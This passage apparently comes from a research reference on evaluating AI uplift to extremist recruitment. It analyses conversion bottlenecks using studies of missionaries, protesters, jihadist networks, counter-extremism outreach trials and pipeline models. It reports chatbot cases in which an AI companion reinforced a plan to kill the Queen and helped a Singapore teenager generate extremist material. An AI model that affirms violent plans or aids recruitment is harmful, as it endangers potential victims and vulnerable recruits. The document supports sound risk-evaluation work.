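This need not contradict Poulsen. The stage that takes up most of the recruiters' time isn't necessarily the one where an extra hour would achieve most. The two settings may also differ. A Brazilian pair already taught about 20 lessons a week, so they had plenty of people to work with, while a pair with no lessons booked might gain much more from finding someone. The bottleneck can differ between two branches of the same organisation that use the same methods, so an evaluator shouldn't assume it is fixed for a group.

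### Sympathisers who never take part

Studies of protest can start with people who already agree with the cause. This makes it easier to see what happens after persuasion has succeeded than in missionary work, where most people approached do not share the missionaries' beliefs.

Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied a large Dutch demonstration against the deployment of cruise missiles. According to *Micromobilization*, their 1987 results showed that 74% of the people they sampled opposed the missiles but only 4%, or about one sympathiser in 18, took part. To take part, a sympathiser had to come into contact with the peace movement, believe that going would have some effect, know other people who intended to go, and be free of obstacles such as illness or work.

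We can't tell from the 74% and the 4% which of these requirements stopped the most people, but we can tell that further persuasion on the issue itself could have achieved little. If the movement had convinced everyone else in the sample, and the new sympathisers had turned out at the same rate as the old ones, attendance would have risen from 4% to 5.4%. An AI system that is very good at changing opinions would therefore have helped these organisers little.

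Klandermans and Oegema also found that friends, relatives and neighbours had more influence on who intended to go than contact from a peace organisation did. That finding concerns intentions rather than attendance, and the two can differ considerably. In a study published in 1994, the two researchers followed people who had said they would sign a Dutch petition against the missiles. Several months later, 18.2% had changed their minds, and 14.8% of those who still intended to sign did not. Overall, about 70 of every 100 people who had intended to sign did so.

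Signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, so this is a considerable loss. Weak commitment explained part of it. People who changed their minds also tended to lack support from those around them, and people who still intended to sign but never did tended to have no contact with anyone who had signed. A test that ends by asking participants whether they would attend a meeting would count all of these people as successes.

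First contact matters for some sympathisers. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, local residents formed an organisation to stop the plant from restarting and to monitor the clean-up. Edward Walsh and Rex Warland found that only 13% of the residents who agreed with these goals took part in its activities. When they asked the others why they had not, the most common answer, from 26%, was that they did not know the organisation existed. Another 8% said that nobody had invited them, and 18% cited family and personal preoccupations. The rest gave various reasons, including economic pressure, a feeling of powerlessness and dislike of the group's tactics.

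These answers allow a rough estimate of how many people would have taken part if the organisation had reached everyone who agreed with its goals. Of every 100 such residents, 13 took part and about 30 were unaware or uninvited. The organisation had presumably reached the other 70 or so, and about 18% of those took part. If it had also reached the remaining 30 and they had responded at the same rate, participation would have risen from 13 to about 18 in every 100.

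This is an increase of roughly 40%, but more than 80 of the 100 would still have stayed at home. The estimate is probably too high, because people who had not noticed a local campaign after a nuclear accident may have cared less than those who had. It also relies on the reasons people gave for not joining, and some may have said they didn't know about the campaign because that was easier than admitting they couldn't be bothered.

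### How far first contact is the bottleneck

The door-to-door rate of 0.1% shows that missionaries lost almost everyone they called on, but it doesn't show that first contact was their bottleneck. Most of the 999 people lost in each thousand might have refused whatever the missionaries said at the door. To identify a bottleneck, an evaluator needs to know how many more people would join if one stage improved and the rest stayed the same, which can't be worked out from the number of people lost at each stage.

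The Brazilian records provide the closest evidence, and they suggest that first contact is not the stage where changes matter most, though only for changes of a particular kind and size. Poulsen measured the effect of making more approaches. He did not measure the effect of making better ones, because no missionary in the data had an assistant that improved what was said on the doorstep. An AI system might do either. His result is directly relevant to a system that only increases the number of approaches, but it provides very little evidence about one that helps recruiters write to each person in a way that earns more trust.

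His estimates also describe small changes around the missionaries' usual level of activity in 2011. Automation could multiply approaches by a hundred or more, and at that volume even a tiny conversion rate could matter. A million approaches would lead to about 135 baptisms at one baptism per 7,400 approaches, or 1,000 at the Washington rate.

Neither figure is a forecast, however, because both rates come from in-person visits by missionaries who had time to teach the people who agreed to listen. A sudden increase in interested people might exceed their capacity, meaning the number of people recruiters can handle at a stage in a given time. Stark reported in 1998 that mission leaders in many countries, including most of Latin America, were limiting the rate of conversion so that newcomers would not overwhelm their congregations.

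The evidence for a later bottleneck is suggestive and comes from different settings. Brazilian lessons went better with a member present, Dutch petitioners needed contact with other signers, and the Freedom Summer applicants who went tended to know someone else who was going. In each case, contact with committed people was associated with a better chance of passing the later stages. But selection could explain part of each result, because none of the researchers randomly assigned the contact.

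It is also unclear what would happen if an AI system took over the later conversations as well. Local members in Brazil could offer a newcomer friendship and a place in a congregation that met every week. A chatbot could perhaps imitate the friendship for a while, but records from 2011 cannot show whether people would then come to a meeting.

Churches and protest movements differ most from clandestine groups at the last stage of recruitment. The Brazilian mission required people to attend church twice before baptism, and the Dutch organisers had no reason to turn anyone away from a demonstration. An extremist group that fears informers may reject people who have passed every earlier stage and want to join.

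## Whether extremist recruitment has the same bottlenecks

Jihadists, like converts to churches, have mostly joined with or through people they already knew. But if a violent group rejects willing applicants because it fears informers, contacting more people may not bring it more members, even if more people reply.

### Friends and relatives among jihadists

Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer, collected biographies of 172 participants in the global jihad for his 2004 book *Understanding Terror Networks*. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of the same name, social bonds came before ideological commitment for the vast majority. Sageman described groups of friends, often living abroad, who grew closer around a mosque and decided together to join. Munson found a similar order among anti-abortion activists, so social bonds may also come before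 belief in some other violent movements.

Sageman acknowledged that the people he could find enough information about were not representative of the rest, and that much of the information came from journalists. He considered the lack of a comparison group the study's greatest limitation. Like the testimonies of American Buddhists, the biographies leave out people who had the same ties but did not join.

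Pinkley (2005), in a review also titled *Understanding Terror Networks*, argues that Sageman underrated recruiters. Sageman wrote that he had found no accounts of al-Qaeda recruiters lurking in mosques. Yet he observed that willing people struggle to join if they don't know how to reach the movement, and that a few cities produced many fighters because someone there could connect volunteers to it. Pinkley regards these connectors as recruiters. If so, the lack of a trusted contact may be the main thing holding back a group of willing friends, and an AI system that writes good messages would not supply one.

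Magouirk, Atran and Sageman (2008), in *Connecting Terrorist Networks*, studied the militant minority within the Southeast Asian group Jemaah Islamiyah that carried out a series of attacks between 2000 and 2005. They found that family ties were also important, while radical Islamic schools played an important but limited role.

By 2008, Sageman was arguing that online radicalisation had replaced face-to-face radicalisation. *Jihad Dramatically Transformed?* criticises him for basing such a large claim on only six cases. The war in Syria soon provided many more cases.

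Sean Reynolds and Mohammed Hafez used press reports and other public sources to study 99 people who left Germany for Syria or Iraq between 2012 and 2015. Before leaving, 71 of them knew at least one of the others personally. When the researchers also counted ties to recruiters, preachers and Salafist organisations, 79 belonged to a single connected network. (Salafism is a strict form of Sunni Islam, and most Salafists are not violent.) The researchers estimated that between 4% and 16% of the 99 had been recruited online.

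The method probably makes the network look denser than it was. The researchers found some of the 99 because a report about another fighter mentioned them as friends who had also left, so people with friends in the movement were more likely to enter the sample. Two people could also count as linked through an organisation with branches in several cities without ever having met.

German police and intelligence agencies reached a similar conclusion about a larger group, without depending on press reports. They analysed 784 people who had left for Syria or Iraq by mid-2016 and recorded what contributed to the start of each person's radicalisation, allowing several factors per person. Like-minded friends appeared in 54% of cases, extremist mosques in 48% and internet contacts in 44%. As radicalisation continued, friends' share rose to 63%. The agencies concluded that the internet mostly played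 a supporting role. They may have missed some online contacts, since a known mosque is easier to watch than a private chat.

The German figures also give a rough idea of how many people had such ties and did not go. At least 624 of the 784 were Salafists, and the domestic intelligence service put the number of Salafists in Germany at about 9,700. More than nine in ten therefore stayed, so belonging to the milieu most fighters came from was far from sufficient to make someone go. The share who left is not a conversion rate for people whom recruiters approached, because most Salafists presumably had no wish to fight.

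None of these studies shows whether a personal tie matters because it persuades the recruit or because it reassures the group.

### Hegghammer's recruiter's dilemma

In *The recruiter's dilemma* (2013), the jihadism researcher Thomas Hegghammer examines recruitment from the group's side. A clandestine group needs people, but each approach to a stranger could expose the recruiter, and each new member could be an informer. The group must therefore judge whether a person is loyal, careful and willing to fight, none of which it can observe directly.

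Hegghammer explains the group's response with signalling theory, which studies how people judge qualities they cannot see. A useful signal is one that is manageable for a genuine recruit but too difficult for an impostor. Enduring years of hardship for the cause is a better signal than praising it, which anyone can do. A group can also ask a trusted member to vouch for the newcomer, or watch how the person behaves when membership starts to require real sacrifices.

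Hegghammer remarks that a recruit who needs a lot of persuading is by definition untrustworthy. An AI system might win over hesitant people who would otherwise have said no, but a cautious group might reject them because they had hesitated.

Hegghammer tested the idea on al-Qaeda's branch in Saudi Arabia, which operated from 2002 to 2006. He gathered information on 260 people named in the group's publications and other sources, with fuller records for 69 of the most active. At least 38 of the 69 (55%) had previously joined a jihad abroad. Recruiters and recruits seem to have first met mostly at private gatherings and lectures, where newcomers generally gained entry through someone already known there.

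The most relevant result for an evaluation of AI is that Hegghammer found no account of anyone being recruited online, although the branch published magazines and films there and its members took part in discussion forums. When people offered to join over the internet, the leaders apologised that they could not accept and encouraged them to form their own cells. The group was turning away willing applicants it had found with almost no effort, so more online replies would probably have added few members.

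Hegghammer had no first-hand accounts from the branch's recruiters, so he inferred their reasoning from who joined and from biographies that the group wrote as propaganda. The group might have left online recruitment out of those biographies to protect its methods. Hegghammer also chose a case in which fear of infiltration was likely to be acute. Insurgents are generally stronger relative to their opponents than terrorists are, so they may have less reason to be so strict about whom they recruit. The Islamic State's online recruiters, whom Berger described a few years later, did try to recruit strangers.

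A variation on the footpath group shows how extra applicants can hinder recruitment. Suppose thieves have joined the group to steal its tools, and the organisers now accept only people an existing member can vouch for. In a normal spring, 40 beginners come to a work day, members can vouch for 12 of them, and 10 join. An AI system then attracts another 20 beginners from a district where no member knows anyone. The organisers spend 20 evenings interviewing them, one evening each, and accept none, so the group still has ten new members. If the organisers would otherwise have spent those evenings with the 12 promising beginners, the group might end up with fewer than ten.

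The result would differ if members knew some of the newcomers, or if the organisers had spare time and a reliable way to check strangers. An evaluator therefore needs to know how a group vets people before deciding whether extra applicants are useful to it.

A person whom a group turns away can still be dangerous. One text from the Saudi group describes a man who became so frustrated at failing to find collaborators that he carried out an attack alone. An evaluator who counts only members would record him as a recruitment failure. An evaluation concerned with violence should also record people who act for a group that never accepted them.

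### Counting replies from extremists

Few researchers have measured how people who support violent extremism respond to messages from strangers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London research organisation, did so in two trials on Facebook, where the people writing the messages hoped to draw recipients away from extremism.

*One to One Online Interventions* (Frenett and Dow, 2016) describes a pilot with ten former extremists. Researchers identified 154 people who seemed at risk, but the former extremists sent only 76 messages. Facebook had removed some accounts, the messaging system malfunctioned, some people turned out not to be at enough risk, and several of the former extremists withdrew. Recipients opened just over 60% of the messages, and 59% of those who opened one reacted in some way.

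These percentages imply about 27 reactions, but ISD counted changing privacy settings or blocking the sender as reactions, as well as replying. Under the five-stage scheme used in this reference, a person who blocks the sender has not passed the reply stage. Most people who replied exchanged at least five messages, but Frenett and Dow do not give a count of those conversations.

*Counter Conversations* (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, 2018) describes a second, larger trial in which former extremists, survivors of attacks and professional counsellors wrote to people who had publicly shown signs of supporting violent extremism.

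| Step in the second trial | People | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| ISD selected the person | 814 | – |
| Someone sent a message | 569 | 70% |
| The person replied | 112 | 20% |
| The two exchanged at least five messages | 76 | 68% |
| The conversation showed a sign of possible benefit | 8 | 11% |

Four in five people did not reply to the message, but those who did usually went on to have a conversation. The trial counted five messages as a conversation, and two people can exchange that many in ten minutes. This is a much lower standard than exchanges on four separate days in a month, and we cannot tell from the trial's figures how many people would have met that higher standard.

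Some of the 457 people who did not reply may never have seen the message, because Facebook put messages from strangers in a secondary inbox that many users seldom checked. If about 60% of recipients opened the message, as in the pilot, then roughly a third of those people replied. Without a record of which messages were opened, an evaluator could mistake a delivery problem for weak writing.

The last row of the table is the least certain. ISD counted a conversation as possibly beneficial if, for example, the person asked to continue it by phone or in a meeting, or suggested that it had changed their mind. Davey and colleagues warn that such statements could be insincere. They also note that two in five of the people who suggested a change of mind stopped posting extremist content on their own pages, but might have continued in private. That fraction is based on eight conversations at most,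 so it is very weak evidence.

Results varied greatly by writer. The best writer in the second trial received replies from 46% of the people contacted and turned 83% of those replies into longer conversations. In the pilot, one writer had a response rate above 90% and two received no replies. These differences make it hard to choose a baseline. An AI system that drew replies from 30% of recipients would do better than the second trial's average but much worse than its best writer.

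Among the people who received messages, the far-right group replied more often than the Islamist group in the pilot but less often in the second trial. The countries, ages and writers changed between trials, so neither result is good evidence of a fixed property of an ideology.

The trials also give some support to Yeo's premise that labour limits personal recruitment. In the second trial, 245 selected people received no message because ISD had too few writers and they had too little time. The pilot asked each writer for only one message a week for sixteen weeks, but several still fell behind. They had full-time jobs and received just £100 a month. A committed recruiter might work much harder, but an AI system could clearly have written the missing messages.

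### Why outreach against extremism is an imperfect proxy

The ISD writers were contacting people to challenge beliefs those people had expressed in public. Recruiters have an easier task in this respect, because they can agree with the person and offer companionship in a shared cause. If this were the only difference, ISD's reply rates would underestimate those for recruitment.

Other differences point the opposite way. ISD wrote to people who had already shown support for extremism, while a group seeking new supporters may write to many people who have shown none. Some recipients may also have answered ISD because they wanted to argue. And someone who suspects a police trap may ignore a recruiter but reply to a counsellor who is open about who they are. No one has measured the size of these errors, and they may not cancel out.

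Even if the early stages matched perfectly, the later ones would remain untested. ISD did not ask anyone to meet a group, pass its vetting or do something for it. A person can enjoy a long conversation with a recruiter and still refuse to do any of these things. ISD also had no randomly chosen comparison group that received no message, so its figures can't show how many people would have changed their behaviour anyway.

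The trials are therefore useful mainly for planning a test. They show that an evaluator needs many recipients to observe even a few later events, and several human writers to form a credible baseline. An evaluator cannot use the trials to estimate an extremist group's conversion rates.

### Radicalisation without a recruiter

The older studies may describe a pattern that is becoming less common. Many people now find extremist material themselves and reach violent beliefs before anyone from a group contacts them. The *Singapore Terrorism Threat Assessment Report 2025* counts eight self-radicalised citizens whom the Internal Security Department had dealt with under the Internal Security Act since July 2024.

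The same assessment found that self-radicalisation had become faster, according to the Singaporean news site Mothership (2025). The department measures the time from a person's first encounter with radical material or people to their acceptance of a violent ideology. Among people dealt with under the Act, this took an average of 24 months before 2015 and 12 months between 2021 and 2025, though one 15-year-old girl took only weeks.

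Singapore has few such cases, so a handful of very fast ones could lower the average considerably. Earlier intervention could also lower it. If the authorities now stop slow radicalisation before a person accepts violence, only the faster cases are counted. The starting date is also uncertain, because people may not remember their first encounter accurately.

The German agencies also found that radicalisation became faster. Among people who left for Syria or Iraq, the median time to radicalise fell from 27 months to 20 after the Islamic State declared its caliphate in June 2014. This makes it less likely that the Singapore trend is only due to chance in a small sample. But the German agencies attributed the change to the appeal of the caliphate, and most of the people they studied had radicalised through in-person contacts, so the faster radicalisation can't simply be credited to the internet,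 still less to AI.

*Singapore continues to face high terrorism threat* (The Star, 2026) reports that Singapore's authorities, in their 2026 assessment, blamed online games and social media for accelerating radicalisation, especially among young people. Comparing average radicalisation times before and after a certain year cannot confirm that games and social media were the cause.

Self-radicalised people leave a group that wants members with less work in the early stages. They arrive already convinced, so the group loses little if its opening messages are poor. It still has to decide whether to trust them, which may make vetting an even tighter bottleneck. A group that only wants violence can skip vetting by encouraging them to act alone, as the Saudi leaders did. A rise in self-radicalisation can therefore have a large effect on attacks even if it barely changes membership.

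### What the chatbot cases show

A chatbot can exchange more messages with one person than most human recruiters could. Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail with a loaded crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot that month, including some about his plan to kill the Queen.

However, Chail chose the chatbot himself, and no group was using it to reach him. The case doesn't show whether people reply when an AI system approaches them, or whether they would go on to meet its operators. Yeo thinks the chatbot reinforced an existing plan, so the amount of conversation can't show how much it changed him.

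The Singapore teenagers raise a similar problem. In *Risk of self-radicalisation among vulnerable individuals*, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs warns that chatbots can affirm a person's radical beliefs with personalised responses. It then cites a 17-year-old, detained in September 2024, who used a chatbot to generate material, as a case of AI facilitating terrorism-related activity. But someone who asks a chatbot to write something for a cause may have adopted that cause long before.

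To separate reinforcement from recruitment, an evaluator would need to know what the person believed and intended before the first exchange, and what similar people did without a chatbot. None of these cases offers that comparison. They do suggest that some people will keep talking to an AI system for a long time, so regular conversation may not always depend on human labour.

### Minors and paid proxies

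Some online networks approach strangers directly and have little need for a long search for trustworthy members. In 2023 the FBI warned of violent online groups that seek out minors and coerce them into harming themselves or producing sexual material. Coercion can replace the friendship and shared belief that earlier research emphasises. If such a network has no formal membership, it may also have no vetting stage that most newcomers fail.

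In that case, first contact and the conversations after it could be the bottleneck, and an AI system that handled them might greatly increase the harm. The evidence for this is poor because police warnings and prosecutions describe people whom a network harmed and seldom count those who ignored or blocked it. Evaluators can't experiment on minors, so they would have to rely on records from platforms and police, and on tests with adults in harmless settings.

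The share of minors among recruits can rise even if no more minors are being recruited. Minors made up 5% of the people who left Germany for Syria or Iraq before the caliphate was declared, 11% in the year after the declaration and 16% in the year after that. But the total number of departures fell sharply in 2015, so the share could have risen because fewer adults left.

Paid proxies need even less commitment. In March 2024, men set fire to an east London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine. The organiser had dealt with Russia's Wagner Group through a messaging app, and others took part for money. This was sabotage on behalf of a state-linked organisation rather than recruitment into an extremist movement, but an extremist group with enough money could use the same arrangement.

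Someone hired for one task need not share the group's beliefs or meet its members. Such a person also knows little that could help the police, so an informer poses less risk to the group. Hegghammer cites the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, who argues that rebel groups with more resources attract larger numbers of less committed people by offering material rewards. For these recruits, the bottleneck may be finding anyone willing and able to do the task.

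AI would not necessarily provide much uplift. A simple offer of money may attract as many people as a carefully written message, in which case the baseline without AI is already high. An AI system could still save the organisers time by answering enquiries. Whether that leads to more completed tasks depends on how many enquiries they could not handle without it.

### Likely bottlenecks by type of recruitment

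The bottlenecks in this table are inferences from the research and cases above. No study has used random assignment to test how many more people join when one stage of extremist recruitment is improved.

| Type of recruitment | Likely bottleneck | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clandestine group that fears informers | Vetting | Moderate: one detailed Saudi case supports a clear theory, but the evidence of recruiters' reasoning is indirect |
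| Recruitment through friends, relatives and local extremist circles | A trusted personal link to someone already involved | Moderate: several studies find such links, but they lack comparable people who did not join |
| One-to-one online approaches to known sympathisers | Getting a reply, and the recruiters' capacity to write and converse | Weak: the counts come from outreach against extremism and stop before any meeting |
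| Self-radicalised people who want to join a group | Finding the group and gaining its trust | Weak: the Saudi group refused online applicants, but other groups may accept them |
| Online networks that coerce minors | First contact or regular conversation | Very weak: known cases leave out most failed approaches |
| Paid proxies for a single task | Finding someone willing and able to do it | Very weak: the conclusion rests on individual cases and research on other armed groups |

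## How a gain at one stage changes the number of recruits

An evaluator who has measured a gain at one stage can estimate its effect on the final number with a simple product:

recruits = first contacts × reply rate × conversation rate × meeting rate × joining rate

Suppose a volunteer group that clears litter from a city's rivers sends 10,000 messages in a season, and 5% of the recipients (500) reply. Of these, 20% (100) go on to regular conversation, 10% of those (10) come to a clean-up, and 20% of those (2) join after the organisers check their references. Each of these four percentages is the conversion rate of one stage.

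### Why the lowest rate may not be the bottleneck

Doubling any one of these rates doubles the number of recruits. Four people join whether the reply rate rises from 5% to 10% or the joining rate rises from 20% to 40%. Sending 20,000 messages has the same effect. The reply rate is the lowest of the four, but that alone doesn't make it the bottleneck.

Stages differ in how far each rate can rise and what the rise would cost. Suppose better wording could lift the reply rate only to 6%, because most residents have no interest in rivers, while lending people waders would lift the meeting rate from 10% to 15%. The group would gain an average of 2.4 members a season with better wording and 3 with waders. The meeting stage is then the bottleneck, although its conversion rate is twice the reply rate. If the group can't afford waders, better wording may still be the best improvement available.

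Reporting a gain in percentage points can hide how much it changes the number of recruits. Five extra points at the reply stage, from 5% to 10%, double the number, while five extra points at the joining stage, from 20% to 25%, raise it only from 2 to 2.5. A ratio is easier to use in the formula than a difference in points. Small ratios also compound. A system that improved all four rates by a fifth would slightly more than double the number who join (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.07). An evaluator who tested the stages separately and dismissed each gain as minor would miss this combined effect.

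### Three outcomes from the same doubling of replies

Suppose an AI system writes the opening messages, and the number of replies doubles from 500 to 1,000. The number of people who join depends on the later stages of recruitment.

If nothing else changes, the new repliers move through the later stages at the same rates as the old ones. The 200 conversations then lead to 20 people coming to a clean-up and 4 joining.

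The organisers may have time for only 100 conversations, though. They still check and send every message themselves, so the AI system has saved them no time. Of the 1,000 people who replied, 200 would be willing to continue, but the organisers can talk to only half of them, and 2 join as before. The formula needs a limit at this stage:

conversations held = the smaller of (people willing to continue) and (conversations the organisers can hold)

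In the records, the conversation rate falls from 20% to 10% because the organisers have run out of evenings. An evaluator who didn't know about this limit might conclude that the AI system had attracted half-hearted people. The estimate of 2 also assumes that the organisers choose whom to talk to at random. If they can tell who is keenest, a larger pool of repliers helps them even when they hold no more conversations.

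The third possibility is selection. People who reply only because the message is unusually well written may care less about rivers. If the extra 500 are a quarter as likely to continue, 5% of them (25) do so, bringing the total to 125 conversations and 2.5 new members on average. This assumes that the 25 behave like everyone else once they are talking to an organiser. If they are also a quarter as likely to pass each of the last two stages, doubling the replies adds only about 0.03 members on average.

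A gain at one stage can reduce recruitment if the organisers have limited time and the extra people are less likely to join. Suppose the number of people willing to continue rises from 100 to 125, but the organisers only have time for 100, and the 25 extra people enjoy chatting but would never come to a river. If the organisers choose at random, on average 20 of their 100 conversations go to people who won't come, and the number who join falls from 2 to 1.6.

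Outreach can grow much faster than recruitment. After the Mormon church lowered its minimum age for missionaries in 2012, the number of missionaries rose by 44% in two years, while annual converts rose by only 9%, the Associated Press reported in 2015. That works out to about 26,000 extra missionaries and about 24,500 extra converts a year, or slightly less than one convert per extra missionary. Before the change, missionaries had averaged between four and five converts a year. We can't tell from the totals whether congregations lacked capacity, the easiest converts had already joined or the younger missionaries were less skilled. Using more detailed records from Brazil, Poulsen found no increase in baptisms from approaching more strangers.

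### Counting the labour an AI system saves

So far the AI system has changed only what the messages say, but it could also take over all of the outreach. If writing and sending a message takes an organiser two minutes, 10,000 of them take about 333 hours. If each conversation takes three hours over the season, the organisers could use the time saved to hold another 100, for a total of 200, and have 33 hours left to read the extra replies.

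If replies double, 200 people are willing to continue, the organisers have time for all of them, and 4 join. If replies stay the same, only 100 people are willing to continue, so the organisers use only half of their new capacity and 2 people join, as before.

| What changes | Replies | Willing to continue | Conversations the organisers can hold | Join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
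| Replies double, and capacity is no obstacle | 1,000 | 200 | 200 or more | 4 |
| Replies double, and capacity stays the same | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| Replies double, but the extra repliers are a quarter as likely to continue | 1,000 | 125 | 125 or more | 2.5 |
| AI takes over outreach, and replies double | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 4 |
| AI takes over outreach, and replies stay the same | 500 | 100 | 200 | 2 |

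When the organisers are already at their limit, neither better messages nor extra hours alone adds recruits, but the two together double the number. An evaluator who tested each separately would find no end-to-end uplift and might wrongly conclude that the system was harmless. A test therefore has to record hours of human work at each stage as well as conversion rates.

The saving also depends on the baseline. Organisers who already use a mail-merge program, which fills names into a standard letter, might spend ten seconds on each message, or 28 hours in total, so an AI system could save them at most 28 hours rather than 333. It may still write better letters than the standard one, but that gain should be counted in the reply rate.

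New work, such as checking AI-written messages, takes up some of the saved time. If an organiser spends half a minute on each message, checking takes 83 hours and leaves time for about 172 conversations instead of 200. With doubled replies, 3.4 people join instead of 4.

*The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automated reviews inside organisations, distinguishes the hours a review saves from what the organisation does with them. Managers might take on more projects or move people elsewhere. The river group's organisers might likewise spend their free evenings with their families, in which case the AI system would make recruitment more pleasant but no more effective. The paper also points out that a high success rate on routine cases does not show whether the cases left to people take longer than average. If an AI system answers the simple questions about dates and boots, the organisers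 are left with the people who have doubts. If those conversations take four hours instead of three, 600 hours cover 150 conversations instead of 200, and 3 people join.

Speeding up one stage has a different effect from improving its conversion rate, because stage times add up while conversion rates multiply. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports measurements from a motor factory where a robotic system saved roughly 150 seconds per motor. Making a motor takes 3,197 seconds in all, so the estimated output of the whole process rose by only about 5%. The same limit applies to a recruiting group whose members can move freely between tasks. If AI removed all the work from a stage that took a tenth of their hours, the group could run the pipeline at most 11% more often.

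### When the quality of one task affects the value of another

Economists have studied similar problems in production. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and one faulty kind was enough. Leaving out the part of his formula that deals with capital, expected output is:

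output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here n is the number of tasks, B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly, and each q is the average share of its full value that the product retains after one worker's task. A cook who ruins one dish in twenty, for example, might have a q of 0.95.

Because the qualities multiply, improving one task helps more when the others go well. The pipeline formula has the same property. One extra percentage point on the river group's reply rate adds 0.4 members a season. A second group whose three later rates are all twice as high would gain 3.2 members from the same increase, eight times as many. An AI system that writes opening messages could therefore add far more recruits to a well-run group than to a badly run one, even if both see the same percentage increase. Evaluators who test with inexperienced volunteers may underestimate how many recruits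 a skilled group would gain.

Unlike the pipeline formula, Kremer's model assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a single production chain, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. At the reply stage, quantity can replace quality, since 20,000 dull messages may bring as many replies as 10,000 good ones. Vetting is closer to Kremer's case, because no number of extra applicants makes up for admitting one informer.

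He also considers production in sequence, where workers can spot a failed item and stop spending effort on it. The most skilled workers then work at the later stages, because a mistake there destroys more accumulated work. In Rembrandt's workshop, assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands. The river group sends 20 messages for each reply and 1,000 for each person who comes to a clean-up. If an AI system is less reliable than the best organisers, the group has good reason to use it for first contact and keep those organisers for the clean-ups. Partial automation might well begin with outreach, though this is an inference from a model of firms.

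In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's idea to workers who divide a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the workers can spend more time on the rest, so automating one task changes the return to automating the others. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the structure of the bottlenecks matters more than the average share of tasks a machine could do.

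In the river group, this mechanism could make a poor writing system useful. Suppose the AI system's messages are slightly worse than the organisers' own, and the reply rate drops from 5% to 4.5%. Suppose also that the organisers use the saved hours to prepare better for their conversations, and the meeting rate rises from 10% to 15%. The group gains 2.7 members instead of 2. A test that measured only replies would show a 10% loss, although end-to-end uplift is 35%.

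The effect of automating a stage can also depend on the stages next to it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a person must check the output of any AI step that stands alone, but only the last output when AI performs several consecutive steps. Adding a step to such a chain saves a check but lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and failures are independent, both succeed 81% of the time.

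A modest improvement in AI may therefore change little until it makes a longer chain of steps worthwhile, when the way work is arranged can shift abruptly. Demirer and colleagues find patterns that support this in data on how firms use AI. The steps that AI performs tend to be adjacent, and similar steps are more likely to be automated when the steps next to them are. For part of this analysis, they used a language model to order each occupation's tasks, but the results also held for business processes that practitioners had ordered.

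A test in which people read every AI-written opening message could understate the labour saved by a group that also lets the system answer replies with little human checking. An extremist group might not accept so little checking, though, given the risk of exposure that Hegghammer describes.

### Recruits who recruit others

The basic formula counts only people the group recruits directly. If each new member brings in m others on average, and each of those does the same, the total is:

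total recruits = direct recruits × (1 + m + m² + …) = direct recruits ÷ (1 − m)

The second form holds only when m is below 1. With m at 0.5, the river group's 2 direct recruits eventually lead to a total of 4. If better outreach doubles the direct recruits, the total doubles to 8. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.75 would also produce 8, with no extra replies to the outreach. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something outside the formula stops it, such as a shortage of people who haven't been asked.

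An AI system that reaches strangers may bring in people with a lower m, as Stark's argument about isolated converts suggests. If the 2 extra members know nobody else who might join, they add only themselves, and the total is 6 instead of 8.

The speed of this process matters too. *Mathematical Modeling of Church Growth* (2018) treats conversion like an infection that enthusiastic believers pass on. In the early stages, the number of enthusiasts after time t is roughly proportional to:

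A₀ × e^(ηt)

A₀ is the number of enthusiasts at the start, and η is a growth rate that depends on how effectively each one makes converts. Doubling A₀ doubles the result, but doubling η squares the growth factor. With 10 enthusiasts at the start and η at 0.1 a year, the formula gives about 74 after 20 years. Doubling the starting number gives 148, while doubling η gives about 546.

These results come from a model, and early exponential growth cannot last in a finite population. They also show that a short test could miss the effect of a gain. In this example, doubling η produces only about 2.5% more enthusiasts after three months, and a test of realistic size would be very unlikely to detect that difference. An evaluator can instead project later growth from the number of people each recruit brings in.

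### How cyber-risk researchers combine the steps

Researchers who study cyberattacks face a similar problem, because an attacker must complete several steps before doing any damage. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's approach, which divides an attack into seven phases, from gathering information about a target to carrying out the attacker's final aim. The approach focuses on finding phases that normally take a lot of resources but could take few with AI.

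Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about thirteen major historical attacks to find which phases took the most resources. The experts estimated how much work and money a Google specialist of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers called any phase that took at least 10% of the total a bottleneck. Weaponisation, the preparation of the malicious software or other means of attack, was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and took about 36% of resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took about 19%.

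A bottleneck in this sense is an expensive phase, and its share of the total cost limits how much saved labour can achieve. If AI made weaponisation free and changed nothing else, an attacker with the same budget could mount about 1.6 times as many attacks. Making only reconnaissance free would allow about 1.2 times as many. An evaluator could ask former recruiters to estimate the hours each stage takes, though a few unusual cases can dominate the averages. For example, the mean cost of the attackers' final phase was $525,000 with the 2020 SolarWinds espionage attack included and $16,500 without it.

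Rodriguez and colleagues also distinguish throughput uplift (more or faster attacks) from capability uplift (more people able to carry out sophisticated attacks). The measures they propose include completion time and success rate, both compared with a baseline. Studies of recruitment likewise need to record both hours and conversion.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, go further and estimate total harm. Their models, developed at the research organisation SaferAI, cover nine kinds of attack and multiply four factors:

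expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

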